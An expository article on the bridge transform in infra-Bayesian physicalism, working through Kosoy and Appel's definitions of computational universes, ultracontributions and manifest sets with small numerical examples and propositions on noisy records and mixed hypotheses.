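# The bridge transform in infra-Bayesian physicalism

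## The question, and the mathematics the answer needs

The bridge transform is a mathematical operation that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021. It takes a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of computer programs, and returns a belief about which facts about those programs the physical world fixes. This is roughly a belief about which programs the universe runs. The operation is the central construction of infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about.

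The bridge transform starts from the question of what makes a physical system carry out a computation. If somebody types 7×9 into a calculator and the display shows 63, most people would agree that the calculator has computed 7×9 and that a stone lying next to it has not, although both are matter under the same laws. Philosophers have offered several accounts of the difference, and Kosoy and Appel turned one based on counterfactuals into mathematics. As Kosoy explained it informally to Daniel Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the test compares how the physical world would look if a program output 0 with how it would look if the program output 1. If the two look completely different, the universe is running the program. If they look the same, it isn't, or at least nobody can be sure that it is. If 7×9 were 42, for example, the calculator would show 42, but the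 stone would look as it does now. In intermediate cases, the two possibilities are overlapping probability distributions, and the size of the overlap determines the probability that the program runs.

But 7×9 cannot be 42, so a theory that compares the two cases must allow false arithmetic without becoming inconsistent. Much of the mathematics below serves that purpose.

Kosoy and Appel needed an answer because of a problem with the usual model of an artificial agent. That model sharply separates the agent from its environment, and every hypothesis the agent holds is a prediction about its own sensory input. The laws of physics alone make no such predictions, since they describe fields and particles. The agent also needs "bridge rules" that translate fields and particles into, say, the pixel values of its camera. These rules are long and complicated, and they distort what the agent finds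 plausible. In Kosoy's example, someone throws a towel over the camera. The hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until every pixel goes black, and that the fine-structure constant then changes, is barely more complex than ordinary physics for an agent that thinks in pixels. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses therefore takes it seriously, though no physicist would. The agent in Kosoy and Appel's theory starts instead from a description of the world in which it has no special place. It knows its own source code, and it searches the world for places where that code runs and for the inputs the code receives there. This search requires a criterion for when the world runs a program.

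### Computational universes and physical states

Kosoy and Appel take a finite set of programs and a finite set of possible outputs. A computational universe y assigns an output to every program, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. For example, suppose the possible outputs are 0 and 1, and there are two programs: p outputs the last binary digit of 7×9, and q outputs 1 if 91 is prime and 0 if it isn't. Then Γ has four members.

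| Computational universe | Output of p | Output of q |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 |

Only 10 is mathematically correct, because 63 is odd and 91 is 7×13. The other three stay in Γ because an agent that hasn't done the calculations can't rule them out. With n one-bit programs, Γ has 2ⁿ members, and only one of them is correct. Programs that never halt have no output, but every y assigns them one anyway, as Kosoy explains in the interview with Filan. No observation could contradict the assigned value, so the agent remains uncertain about it.

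The physical side is another finite set, Φ. Each physical state x in Φ is one complete way for the physical world to be, either at a moment or over a whole history. Φ needs no further structure and can differ between hypotheses. One hypothesis about a calculator might have just two states, "display shows 0" and "display shows 1", while the states in another specify the charge on every transistor. For a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that switch on and off by a local rule) with nine cells and two time steps, Φ could be the set of all 2¹⁸ = 262,144 conceivable histories. Φ can vary because an agent can't know in advance which way of describing physical states will make the laws of physics simple. Γ is the same under every hypothesis, so two hypotheses that describe the physical world in entirely different terms can still disagree about which programs run.

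A hypothesis is then a joint belief Θ about pairs (y, x). If we consider p alone, y is 0 or 1. For a calculator that displays p's output, Θ allows the pairs (0, display shows 0) and (1, display shows 1) and excludes the two mismatches. For a stone, Φ might have the single state "stone", which Θ allows with either output. Kosoy calls the link in the calculator case entanglement, and the bridge transform exploits it.

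### Why beliefs are sets

Neither of those two beliefs includes a probability that p outputs 1, so a Bayesian agent would have to supply one. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory of learning that Kosoy and Appel built on, lets the agent hold a set of probability assignments without weighting them. This kind of uncertainty is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, distinguish it from ordinary uncertainty by whether the agent has any grounds for choosing a prior. They also built the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for simple one-step decision problems. Under Knightian uncertainty, its worst-case shortfall from the best policy was smaller than that of classical agents.

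The general argument for sets is that an agent inside the world can't hold a complete model of it, because the world contains the agent and much else. Any list of exact hypotheses the agent could write down therefore omits the truth, and Bayesian learning can then go badly wrong. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives the example of an observer who assumes a coin of unknown bias and sees 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. At the end of each run, the observer assigns a probability near 2/3 to the side that won't appear at all in the next run, and these predictions never improve.

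Her second example is a bet on one of two independent yes-or-no questions, each with probability 1/2 of the answer yes. Omega, who predicts both the answers and the bettor excellently, chooses which question to ask. A correct bet wins $1.10, a wrong one loses $1, and the bettor may decline. A Bayesian holds a single joint distribution, and under any such distribution one of the two answers to the question he is asked has probability at least 1/2, so he expects to gain at least five cents by betting. But Omega asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. He is right about both only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round (0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1.00 = −0.475). An infra-Bayesian bettor holds the set of all distributions that agree on the answers and differ over how Omega chooses. For every way of betting, the set contains a distribution with a negative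 expected payoff. The infra-Bayesian therefore declines, which is worth zero under every distribution in the set.

### Contributions, ultracontributions and worst-case loss

The objects that make this precise are easiest to understand with two outcomes. Let (a, b) assign weight a to "p outputs 0" and weight b to "p outputs 1".

A contribution is an assignment of non-negative weights that sum to at most 1. For example, (0.3, 0.5) is a contribution, but (0.7, 0.6) is not because its weights sum to 1.3. A probability distribution is a contribution whose weights sum to exactly 1.

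An ultracontribution is a non-empty set of contributions that is closed (it includes its own boundary), convex (it includes every mixture of its members) and downward closed (if it includes a contribution, it includes every smaller one). Suppose an agent believes only that p outputs 1 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. The matching ultracontribution, B, consists of all (a, b) with a ≤ 0.8, b ≤ 0.6 and a + b ≤ 1. It contains (0.5, 0.5), and therefore (0.3, 0.5), but not (0.9, 0.1).

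Total uncertainty, ⊤, is the set of all contributions, which here means every (a, b) with a + b ≤ 1. It is a weaker belief than fifty-fifty, which contains only the contributions with a ≤ 0.5 and b ≤ 0.5.

To make decisions, an agent needs an expected loss. Given a non-negative loss f, each contribution θ yields the usual weighted sum θ(f) = Σ θ(x) f(x), and the belief as a whole yields the largest of these:

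Θ(f) = max of θ(f) over all θ in Θ.

The agent picks the action that minimizes this worst case. The figures below are for the belief B and two actions whose losses depend on p's output.

| Action | Loss if p outputs 0 | Loss if p outputs 1 | Expected loss at fifty-fifty | Worst case over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Second | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

A fifty-fifty Bayesian takes the first action and the holder of B takes the second. The worst case for the first action is (0.8, 0.2) and for the second (0.4, 0.6), so the two figures in the last column come from different distributions. Requiring closure, convexity and downward closure doesn't change the worst-case losses, because adding boundary points, mixtures and smaller contributions never raises the maximum. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, an article that applies the theory to quantum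 measurement, also recalls the converse, that the worst-case losses for all possible f completely determine the ultracontribution.

When f is 1 on some event and 0 elsewhere, the same article calls Θ(f) the event's ultraprobability. It is the largest probability that any contribution in the belief gives to the event. Under B, "p outputs 0" has ultraprobability 0.8 and "p outputs 1" has 0.6, which sum to 1.4. Under ⊤, each has ultraprobability 1. A low ultraprobability is more informative than a high one, which means only that the belief leaves the event open. For example, because the probability of "p outputs 1" can't exceed 0.6 under B, every full distribution in B gives "p outputs 0" a probability of at least 0.4.

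Sets also give meaning to "suppose that p outputs 0". Kosoy keeps only the contributions with zero weight on the other output. From ⊤ this leaves everything up to (1, 0), which is full certainty that p outputs 0. From the fifty-fifty belief it leaves nothing above (0.5, 0), so half the weight is lost. An agent already certain that p outputs 1 has only (0, 0) left, so its supposition is empty. This is a small version of the problem with 7×9 = 42, and it explains why the theory needs Knightian uncertainty about programs in particular.

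### Three operations on beliefs

The definition of the bridge transform uses three operations on contributions. Applying one of them to an ultracontribution means applying it to every member. Let θ be a contribution about p's output and a lamp that is either dark or lit.

A pushforward moves the weight on each possibility to wherever a given function sends that possibility. Weights that land in the same place add up. The function in the table below sets p's output to 1 and leaves the lamp unchanged. A function from Γ to Γ, like this one, is called a reassignment.

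Restricting to an event keeps the weights inside it and sets the rest to zero. The event in the table is "the lamp matches the output", meaning dark with 0 or lit with 1.

| Output of p, lamp | θ | θ after the pushforward | θ after the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, dark | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, lit | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, dark | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1, lit | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

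Bayesian conditioning would then divide the last column by 0.7, giving about 0.71 and 0.29. Restriction omits this division, which is why the theory works with contributions and not just distributions.

A projection drops one component and adds up the weights of points that differ only in that component. Dropping the lamp from θ leaves 0.7 on output 0 and 0.3 on output 1, and dropping the output leaves 0.6 on dark and 0.4 on lit. Projection is the pushforward along the function that drops the component.

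### The manifest set

We also need a way to write down which facts about computation are physical facts. The manifest set α is the subset of Γ containing the computational universes that the physical world does not distinguish. A smaller α means that the physical world fixes more facts about computation. With p and q as before, four of the possible manifest sets are:

| α | Facts the physical world fixes | Realized programs |
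|---|---|---|
| {10} | both outputs | p and q |
| {10, 11} | p outputs 1 | p |
| {00, 11} | p and q have the same output | none |
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | none | none |

A program is realized when its output is the same in every member of α. In the third row, neither output is a physical fact but their equality is, which a list of realized programs would omit. A program with more than two possible outputs can also be partly realized. For example, if a calculator's broken display shows only the final 3 of 63, α contains every universe in which 7×9 ends in 3.

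The computational universe y must belong to α, since the physical world must be compatible with the outputs that programs actually have. Of the 64 ways to pair one of the four universes with one of the 16 subsets of Γ, 32 meet this condition.

For the working calculator, every member of α makes 7×9 equal to 63, while for the stone, some members make it 42. The criterion is broad in some cases, because 63 tiles laid in a 7 by 9 rectangle determine the product as surely as a display does.

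The agent looks for itself by applying the same test to its own code, a program that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. Kosoy gives Filan the example of an agent that wonders whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers its own program with the input "red room", supposes first that the output is "lift the left hand" and then that it is "lift the right hand", and compares the physical world in the two cases. If the worlds differ, the program is running on that input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room. The manifest set does not record how many times a program runs, and Kosoy accepts that one copy of the agent with a given history therefore counts the same as eighty. She also doubts that the number of copies is well defined. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is unclear how to count a computer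 that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or one with thicker wires.

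## How the bridge transform is defined, with a world that records one output

The bridge transform takes a joint belief Θ about pairs (y, x) and returns a belief Br(Θ) about triples (y, α, x), where α is the manifest set. A belief here is a set of contributions. In Kosoy and Appel's Definition 1.1, a contribution θ on triples belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions.

- The membership condition: θ has weight only on triples in which y is a member of α.
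- The reassignment condition: take any reassignment s, replace y with s(y) in every triple, delete the weight wherever s(y) is not a member of α, and forget α. For every choice of s, the contribution that remains must belong to Θ.

In symbols, the reassignment condition is

pr χ s⁎ θ ∈ Θ for every s: Γ → Γ,

where s⁎ is the pushforward that replaces y with s(y), χ is the restriction to triples in which y is a member of α, and pr is the projection that drops α.

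The membership condition is the earlier requirement that the physical world be compatible with programs' actual outputs. The table illustrates the reassignment condition for one program with possible outputs 0 and 1, and a physical record that reads 0 or 1. It shows a contribution θ with weight on three triples, and what happens to θ under the reassignment that sends every y to 1.

| Triple (y, α, x) | Weight | Triple with y set to 1 | Is 1 in α? | What is left on pairs (y, x) |
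|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, {0}, 0) | 0.4 | (1, {0}, 0) | no | nothing |
| (0, {0, 1}, 0) | 0.3 | (1, {0, 1}, 0) | yes | 0.3 on (1, 0) |
| (1, {1}, 1) | 0.3 | (1, {1}, 1) | yes | 0.3 on (1, 1) |

The result has weight 0.3 on "output 1, record 0" and 0.3 on "output 1, record 1". If Θ contains this contribution, θ must still pass the tests for the other reassignments. If Θ doesn't contain it, θ is not in Br(Θ).

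A large α is a strong claim, because it means that the physical state x could be just as it is whichever member of α had the correct outputs. We can check this claim against Θ, the agent's belief about which outputs go with which physical states. In the middle row of the table, α = {0, 1} means that the record could read 0 even if the program output 1. Setting y to 1 while the record stays at 0 gives exactly this combination, so Θ must allow it. In the top row, α = {0} does not mean this, because the physical world there fixes the output at 0. When y is set to 1, deletion therefore removes the weight before the comparison with Θ.

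Kosoy told Filan that α stands for the facts about the computational universe that the physics "encodes, or knows". If we change the outputs of programs in any way that keeps those facts true, the agent must regard the resulting world as possible.

### A world that copies the output

The smallest world that runs a program has one program, whose output is 0 or 1, and one record that copies the output. Here Γ = {0, 1} and Φ = {0, 1}. The agent knows only that the record is a faithful copy, so Θ is total uncertainty on the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1). Θ therefore contains every contribution that has no weight on the mismatched pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0).

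There are 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 triples, since {0, 1} has four subsets, and eight of them satisfy the membership condition. Four of those eight combine an output with the wrong record. The identity reassignment, which changes nothing, rules them out because forgetting α leaves weight on a mismatched pair. The remaining four are (0, {0}, 0), (0, {0, 1}, 0), (1, {1}, 1) and (1, {0, 1}, 1). Γ has two members, so there are four reassignments to try on each.

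| Reassignment | Starting from (0, {0, 1}, 0) | Starting from (0, {0}, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | (0, 0), in line with Θ | (0, 0), in line with Θ |
| Always 0 | (0, 0), in line with Θ | (0, 0), in line with Θ |
| Always 1 | (1, 0), contrary to Θ | nothing left |
| Swap 0 and 1 | (1, 0), contrary to Θ | nothing left |

The triple with α = {0, 1} fails. If the physical world left the output open, a record of 0 would have to be compatible with an output of 1, and the agent knows that it isn't. Mixing the triple with others doesn't change this, because weights are never negative, so nothing can cancel the weight that lands on (1, 0). Every contribution in Br(Θ) therefore gives this triple weight zero.

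The triple with α = {0} passes. Where a reassignment leaves nothing, the result is the zero contribution, which belongs to every ultracontribution.

By symmetry, (1, {1}, 1) passes and (1, {0, 1}, 1) fails. Mixtures of the two passing triples also pass. With weight a on (0, {0}, 0) and weight b on (1, {1}, 1), the identity gives a on (0, 0) and b on (1, 1), "always 0" keeps only a, "always 1" keeps only b, and the swap keeps neither. All four results are in Θ, so Br(Θ) is total uncertainty on these two triples.

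In both triples α has a single member, so the program is realized. The event "the program is not realized" has ultraprobability 0, while "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" each have ultraprobability 1. The agent is certain that the world runs the program but has no idea what the output is.

If the world keeps no record of the output, Φ can have a single state, "stone". Let Θ be total uncertainty on (0, stone) and (1, stone). All four reassignments send the triple (0, {0, 1}, stone) to one of those two pairs, and Θ allows both, so α = {0, 1} is allowed and the program may be unrealized. The triple (0, {0}, stone) is also allowed, since the reassignments that change its output only delete weight. Every contribution that meets the membership condition is in Br(Θ), because Θ contains all contributions on the pairs and no reassignment can raise the total weight above 1. "Realized" and "not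 realized" therefore each have ultraprobability 1, so this world leaves open whether the program runs, whereas the copying world settles that it does.

### The rule for beliefs without probabilities

The calculation for these two worlds extends to any belief that only divides pairs into possible and impossible ones. Let Q be the set of possible pairs, and let Θ be total uncertainty on Q, written ⊤_Q. For a physical state x, let Q(x) be the set of computational universes y for which (y, x) is in Q. These are the universes compatible with x. Then a triple (y, α, x) is possible under Br(⊤_Q) exactly when

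y ∈ α and α ⊆ Q(x),

and Br(⊤_Q) is total uncertainty on the triples that satisfy this.

No other triple is possible. Suppose θ gives positive weight to (y, α, x), and α has a member y′ that is incompatible with x. The reassignment that sends everything to y′ moves this weight to (y′, α, x), where it survives the deletion because y′ is in α. Forgetting α then leaves positive weight on (y′, x), which is not in Q, so θ fails the condition.

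Conversely, suppose that θ has weight only on triples that satisfy the rule, and take any reassignment s. The weight on (y, α, x) moves to (s(y), x) if s(y) is in α and disappears otherwise. Since every member of α is compatible with x, each such (s(y), x) is in Q. All the remaining weight lies in Q and sums to at most 1, so the result is in Θ.

The rule saves a great deal of work. Consider again the two programs p (the last binary digit of 7×9) and q (whether 91 is prime), with the four computational universes 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a calculator that displays the output of p only. Γ has four members, so there are 4⁴ = 256 reassignments, and 64 triples meet the membership condition. With the rule we need only look at which universes are compatible with each display. "Display shows 1" is compatible with 10 and 11, which leaves four triples:

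| y | α | Is p realized? | Is q realized? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | {10} | yes | yes |
| 10 | {10, 11} | yes | no |
| 11 | {11} | yes | yes |
| 11 | {10, 11} | yes | no |

"Display shows 0" gives four more triples, with 00 and 01 in place of 10 and 11. So 8 of the 64 triples remain, and p is realized in all of them, which means the calculator certainly runs p. As with the stone, this leaves open whether anything in the world runs q, because a manifest set can always be replaced by a smaller one that contains y.

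The argument for excluding triples used only constant reassignments, which send every universe to the same place. For beliefs of this kind, those four tests give the same result as all 256. Beliefs that involve probabilities need other reassignments as well. Suppose there is one program and one physical state, and Θ contains all contributions whose total weight is at most 0.5. Let θ put weight 0.5 on (0, {0}) and 0.5 on (1, {1}), leaving out the physical state. "Always 0" deletes the second half and "always 1" deletes the first, so each leaves a weight of 0.5, which is in Θ. Only the identity keeps both halves, and their total weight of 1 is twice what Θ permits. It is less clear whether the definition should use every reassignment, and *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* expresses doubt that this is fully principled.

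### The transform leaves the original belief intact

Kosoy and Appel offer the reading above, that outputs may change as long as the facts known by physics stay the same, as the intuition behind the definition. They add that this intuition isn't what led them to the definition, and that most of the justification lies in its mathematical properties. The properties therefore matter more than they would for a definition derived from an analysis of what computing is, which raises the question of whether a different definition could have the same properties. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2025 article that restates the definition and proposes a replacement, lists as an open problem finding a set of properties and proving that only one bridge transform has them all.

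The most basic property is Proposition 2.1. For every joint belief Θ, Br(Θ) exists, and forgetting α in it gives back exactly Θ.

The bridge transform exists in the sense that the contributions meeting the two conditions form an ultracontribution. For a fixed s, the operation of reassigning, deleting and forgetting is linear, continuous and order-preserving. Since Θ is closed, convex and downward closed, so is the set of contributions that the operation sends into Θ, and this set contains the zero contribution. Br(Θ) is the intersection of these sets over all s with the set of contributions that meet the membership condition. Intersection preserves all of these properties.

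Kosoy and Appel prove the claim about forgetting α in two directions, in the separately published *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I*. Given any θ in Θ, they build a contribution θ* on triples by setting α = {y} everywhere, so that the weight θ has on (y, x) goes to (y, {y}, x). Applying a reassignment s keeps the weight at each y that s leaves fixed and deletes the weight at each y that s moves out of {y}. The result is θ with some of its weight removed, which is in Θ because Θ is downward closed, so θ* is in Br(Θ). Forgetting α in θ* returns θ, so every member of Θ comes from some member of Br(Θ).

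In the copying world, for instance, let θ have weight 0.3 on (0, 0) and 0.7 on (1, 1). Then θ* has 0.3 on (0, {0}, 0) and 0.7 on (1, {1}, 1). "Always 1" deletes the 0.3 and keeps the 0.7, and Θ contains the result.

The other direction uses the reassignment condition only for the identity. For any member of Br(Θ), the identity moves nothing, and nothing is deleted because the membership condition already holds. Forgetting α therefore gives a member of Θ.

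So the bridge transform adds a belief about manifest sets without changing what the agent believed about programs and physics. If Θ contains a full probability distribution, so does Br(Θ), because θ* has the same total weight as θ. A drawback is that the choice α = {y}, which means that the physical world fixes the output of every program, passes for every Θ. The agent can therefore be sure that some programs are running, but it can never rule out that all of them are.

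### The reassignment condition as an inequality

Checking whether a contribution lies in Θ can be awkward when Θ is a complicated set. Lemma 1 of the proofs replaces the check with a comparison of numbers. A contribution θ meets the reassignment condition if and only if, for every reassignment s and every function g that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (y, x),

Σ θ(y, α, x) · [s(y) ∈ α] · g(s(y), x) ≤ Θ(g).

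The sum runs over all triples, and the square bracket is 1 if s(y) is in α and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is the worst-case expectation of g under Θ.

The lemma relies on the fact that worst-case expectations determine an ultracontribution. A contribution belongs to Θ exactly when its expectation of g is at most Θ(g) for every function g. For example, let Θ be the belief that p outputs 1 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and let g be 1 on output 0 and 0 on output 1. Then Θ(g) is the ultraprobability of "p outputs 0", which is 0.8. The contribution (0.9, 0.1) is not in Θ, because its expectation of g is 0.9.

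We still have to calculate the expectation of g after reassigning y, deleting weight and forgetting α. Forgetting α doesn't change the expectation, because g doesn't depend on α. Deleting weight has the same effect as replacing g with 0 where the weight was deleted, which is what the bracket does. The expectation of g after moving y to s(y) equals the expectation of g(s(y), x) before the move. Together these steps give the left-hand side.

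The inequality makes it easy to reject a contribution, since a single pair of s and g that violates it is enough. It also gives a useful bound. Choose a computational universe y′ and a physical state x′, let s send everything to y′, and let g be 1 on the pair (y′, x′) and 0 elsewhere. The inequality becomes:

the weight of θ on triples with physical state x′ and y′ ∈ α ≤ the ultraprobability of (y′, x′) under Θ.

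In the copying world, the pair (1, 0) has ultraprobability 0, so any triple in which the record reads 0 and α includes 1 has weight 0, as we found with the table.

### Every member of the manifest set must fit the physical state

Part of the rule for beliefs without probabilities holds for all joint beliefs. We say y′ is compatible with x if at least one contribution in Θ gives the pair (y′, x) positive weight. By Proposition 2.7, if any contribution in Br(Θ) gives a triple (y, α, x) positive weight, then every member of α is compatible with x. This follows from the bound just given, because an incompatible pair has ultraprobability 0.

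*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* takes a slightly longer route, through a lemma that is interesting in its own right. If we change y to s(y) in a member of Br(Θ) and delete the weight where s(y) is not in α, the result is also a member of Br(Θ). This is because one reassignment followed by another is itself a reassignment, so the old contribution already satisfies every condition that the new one must satisfy. Thus if an agent considers (0, {0, 1}, x) possible, it must also consider (1, {0, 1}, x) possible. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* explains the same closure property with arithmetic. An agent whose beliefs have this property cannot know that 7×9 is 63 unless something in the physical world computes 7×9.

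Kosoy and Appel also derive a limit on how uninformative Br(Θ) can be. Br(Θ) always lies inside the belief formed from Θ by attaching to each pair (y, x) the set of all computational universes compatible with x and allowing smaller manifest sets as well. The two beliefs are equal when Θ is total uncertainty on a set of pairs.

This suggests a simpler definition without reassignments, in which α could be any set that contains y and consists of universes compatible with x. It would give the same answers as the bridge transform for the copying world and for the stone. But compatibility is yes-or-no, and real records are imperfect. Suppose that the record shows the wrong output with a probability of one in a million, whichever output the program has. Both outputs are then compatible with both readings, so the simpler definition would give "not realized" an ultraprobability of 1, the same as for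 the stone.

The reassignment condition gives a more sensible result. The pairs "output 1, record 0" and "output 0, record 1" each have ultraprobability one in a million. By the bound from Lemma 1, α = {0, 1} can have weight at most one in a million with each reading of the record, or two in a million in total. An almost perfect record therefore leaves the agent almost certain that the program runs.

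## A record blurred by noise or masked by a coin flip

Most physical traces of a computation are much less reliable than a record that is wrong one time in a million. A program's output may only change the probabilities of physical events, as a weak signal changes the probability that a detector clicks. For one program with two possible outputs, Kosoy and Appel found the exact ultraprobability that the program is unrealized, which depends on a single number.

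Suppose the program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is dark or lit with odds that depend on the output. The agent knows the odds but has no idea what the output is.

| | Dark | Lit |
|---|---|---|
| Odds if the output is 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Odds if the output is 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A total weight of at most 1 can be split between the two outputs in any way, and each output's share is then split between dark and lit in the proportions of its row. Θ consists of the resulting contributions and all smaller ones. The ultraprobability of each pair is therefore its entry in the table. For example, "output 1, dark" has ultraprobability 0.4, reached when output 1 has weight 1.

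### The distance between two sets of odds

The number that matters is the total variation distance between the two rows. To calculate it, add up the differences between the rows and halve the result:

(|0.7 − 0.4| + |0.3 − 0.6|) / 2 = 0.3.

Equivalently, the lecture slides *Coupling and convergence* define it as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The slides use it to measure how unfair a die is. A die that lands on each of two faces with probability 1/3 and on each of the other four with probability 1/12 is at distance 1/3 from a fair die.

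The overlap is the sum of the smaller probabilities in the last row of the table, 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The overlap and the distance always sum to 1, because the smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference. The overlap is also the lowest possible sum of two error rates for somebody who guesses the output from the lamp alone: the probability of a wrong guess if the output is 0, and the probability of a wrong guess if it is 1. The best rule is to guess 0 when the lamp is dark and 1 when it is lit, which gives error rates of 0.3 and 0.4.

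Suppose we describe the lamp as a mixture: with probability 1 − p, it follows odds that don't depend on the program's output, and with probability p, it follows odds that may. By Proposition 2.5, the smallest possible p is the total variation distance.

The value of p can't be smaller because the part that ignores the program contributes equally to any event's probability under both outputs. Only the other part can make the two probabilities differ, and by at most p.

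In the mixture with p = 0.3, the lamp ignores the program with probability 0.7, in which case it is dark with probability 4/7 and lit with probability 3/7. With probability 0.3, it shows the program's output, dark for 0 and lit for 1. The lamp is therefore dark with probability 0.7 × 4/7 + 0.3 = 0.7 if the output is 0, as required, and with probability 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4 if the output is 1.

### The ultraprobability that the program is unrealized

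Proposition 2.6 states that under Br(Θ), the event "the program is unrealized", meaning α = {0, 1}, has ultraprobability

1 − (total variation distance between the two sets of odds).

For the lamp, this is 0.7. The proof has two halves, showing that the ultraprobability can't exceed 0.7 and that it does reach 0.7.

The upper limit follows from the same bound, using constant reassignments, as for the almost perfect record. With "always 1", the pair "output 1, dark" limits the weight on triples with α = {0, 1} and a dark lamp to 0.4. With "always 0", the pair "output 0, lit" limits the weight on those with a lit lamp to 0.3. Their total weight is therefore at most 0.7. The overlap appears because, for each state of the lamp, we choose the output that makes that state less likely.

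To show that the ultraprobability reaches 0.7, we need one member of Br(Θ) with that much weight on α = {0, 1}. Kosoy and Appel put all the weight on output 0 and assign α = {0, 1} to the overlap.

| Triple (y, α, lamp) | Weight | After any reassignment that sends 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, {0, 1}, dark) | 0.4 | 0.4 on "output 1, dark" |
| (0, {0, 1}, lit) | 0.3 | 0.3 on "output 1, lit" |
| (0, {0}, dark) | 0.3 | nothing |

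The identity and "always 0" leave every y at 0, so forgetting α gives 0.7 on dark and 0.3 on lit, which are the odds for output 0. "Always 1" and the swap both send 0 to 1 and leave 0.4 on dark and 0.3 on lit. Neither weight exceeds the odds for output 1, which are 0.4 and 0.6, so Θ includes this smaller contribution too. The original contribution therefore passes all four tests, and it puts weight 0.7 on α = {0, 1}.

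Strictly, the overlap sets only a lower bound on the probability that the program runs, though Kosoy's informal account to Filan treated it as the probability itself. Every full probability distribution in Br(Θ) gives "realized" a probability of at least 0.3, but some give it 1, because a manifest set can always shrink to {y}.

Even without this feature of the transform, the belief about the lamp would leave room for doubt, because it includes the odds under each output but not how the lamp's behavior in one case relates to its behavior in the other. Two hidden facts could settle in advance how the lamp would respond to output 0 and to output 1. By the coupling lemma, stated in the lecture slides *Introduction to Stochastic Processes I*, the smallest possible probability that the two responses differ is the total variation distance between their distributions, which is 0.3 here. At that minimum,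 the lamp would be dark either way with probability 0.4, lit either way with probability 0.3, and would match the output with probability 0.3. But the two responses could also be independent, and then they would differ with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The odds under each output are the same in both cases.

### A coin that flips the recorded bit

Suppose the program writes its output to a one-bit record, and a biased coin, independent of the output, flips the recorded bit with probability q. The record is then 1 with probability q if the output is 0, and with probability 1 − q if the output is 1. As *Introduction to Stochastic Processes I* calculates, the distance between two biased coins is the difference between their biases, which here is |1 − 2q|. The ultraprobability that the program is unrealized is therefore 1 − |1 − 2q|.

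| Probability of a flip, q | Total variation distance | Ultraprobability of "unrealized" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A 10% error rate gives 0.2 rather than 0.1 because a record that is wrong 10% of the time has the same probabilities as one that is replaced by a fair coin toss 20% of the time. The toss matches the output by luck in half of those cases. By Proposition 2.5, 0.2 is the largest share of cases in which the record could be independent of the program. The table is symmetric around q = 0.5 because a record that is always wrong determines the output as completely as one that is always right.

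At q = 0.5, the record is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the program outputs, so it carries no information about the program. A one-time pad encrypts a message bit in the same way. The transform treats this record like the stone, even if a machine calculated the output and wrote it down just before the coin landed. The result would change if the physical states in Φ also described that earlier moment.

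Repeating the record reduces the overlap when q isn't 0.5. Suppose the output goes to three records, each flipped independently with probability 0.1. Each of the eight possible readings has one probability if the output is 0 and another if it is 1. The smaller of the two is 0.001 for 000 and for 111, and 0.009 for each of the other six readings. The overlap is the sum of these smaller probabilities, 2 × 0.001 + 6 × 0.009 = 0.056, down from 0.2 for a single record.

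This is consistent with Kosoy's view that the number of copies of a program is meaningless. In the same conversation with Filan, she allowed that a hypothesis may give the agent's existence some probability. Extra noisy copies raise that probability, here from at least 0.8 to at least 0.944. An extra perfect copy doesn't change it.

### Mixing two hypotheses

A coin can also represent doubt about which of two hypotheses is true. In Kosoy and Appel's example, Θ₁ is the belief about the copying world, which is total uncertainty on the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1). Θ₂ is total uncertainty on (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the record reverses the output. The program is certainly realized under either hypothesis.

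The even mixture ½Θ₁ + ½Θ₂ contains every contribution that is the sum of half a member of Θ₁ and half a member of Θ₂. To see whether the program can be unrealized under the mixture, consider the contribution that puts weight 0.5 on each of (0, {0, 1}, 0) and (0, {0, 1}, 1).

A reassignment that leaves 0 alone puts half the weight on (0, 0), supplied by Θ₁, and half on (0, 1), supplied by Θ₂. A reassignment that sends 0 to 1 puts half on (1, 0), supplied by Θ₂, and half on (1, 1), supplied by Θ₁. The contribution passes every test and has all its weight on α = {0, 1}, so "unrealized" has ultraprobability 1 under the transform of the mixture. If we transformed each hypothesis first and then mixed the results, it would have ultraprobability 0.

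Proposition 2.12 shows that the discrepancy can only go in one direction. For any two joint beliefs on the same sets and any p between 0 and 1,

p·Br(Θ₁) + (1 − p)·Br(Θ₂) ⊆ Br(p·Θ₁ + (1 − p)·Θ₂).

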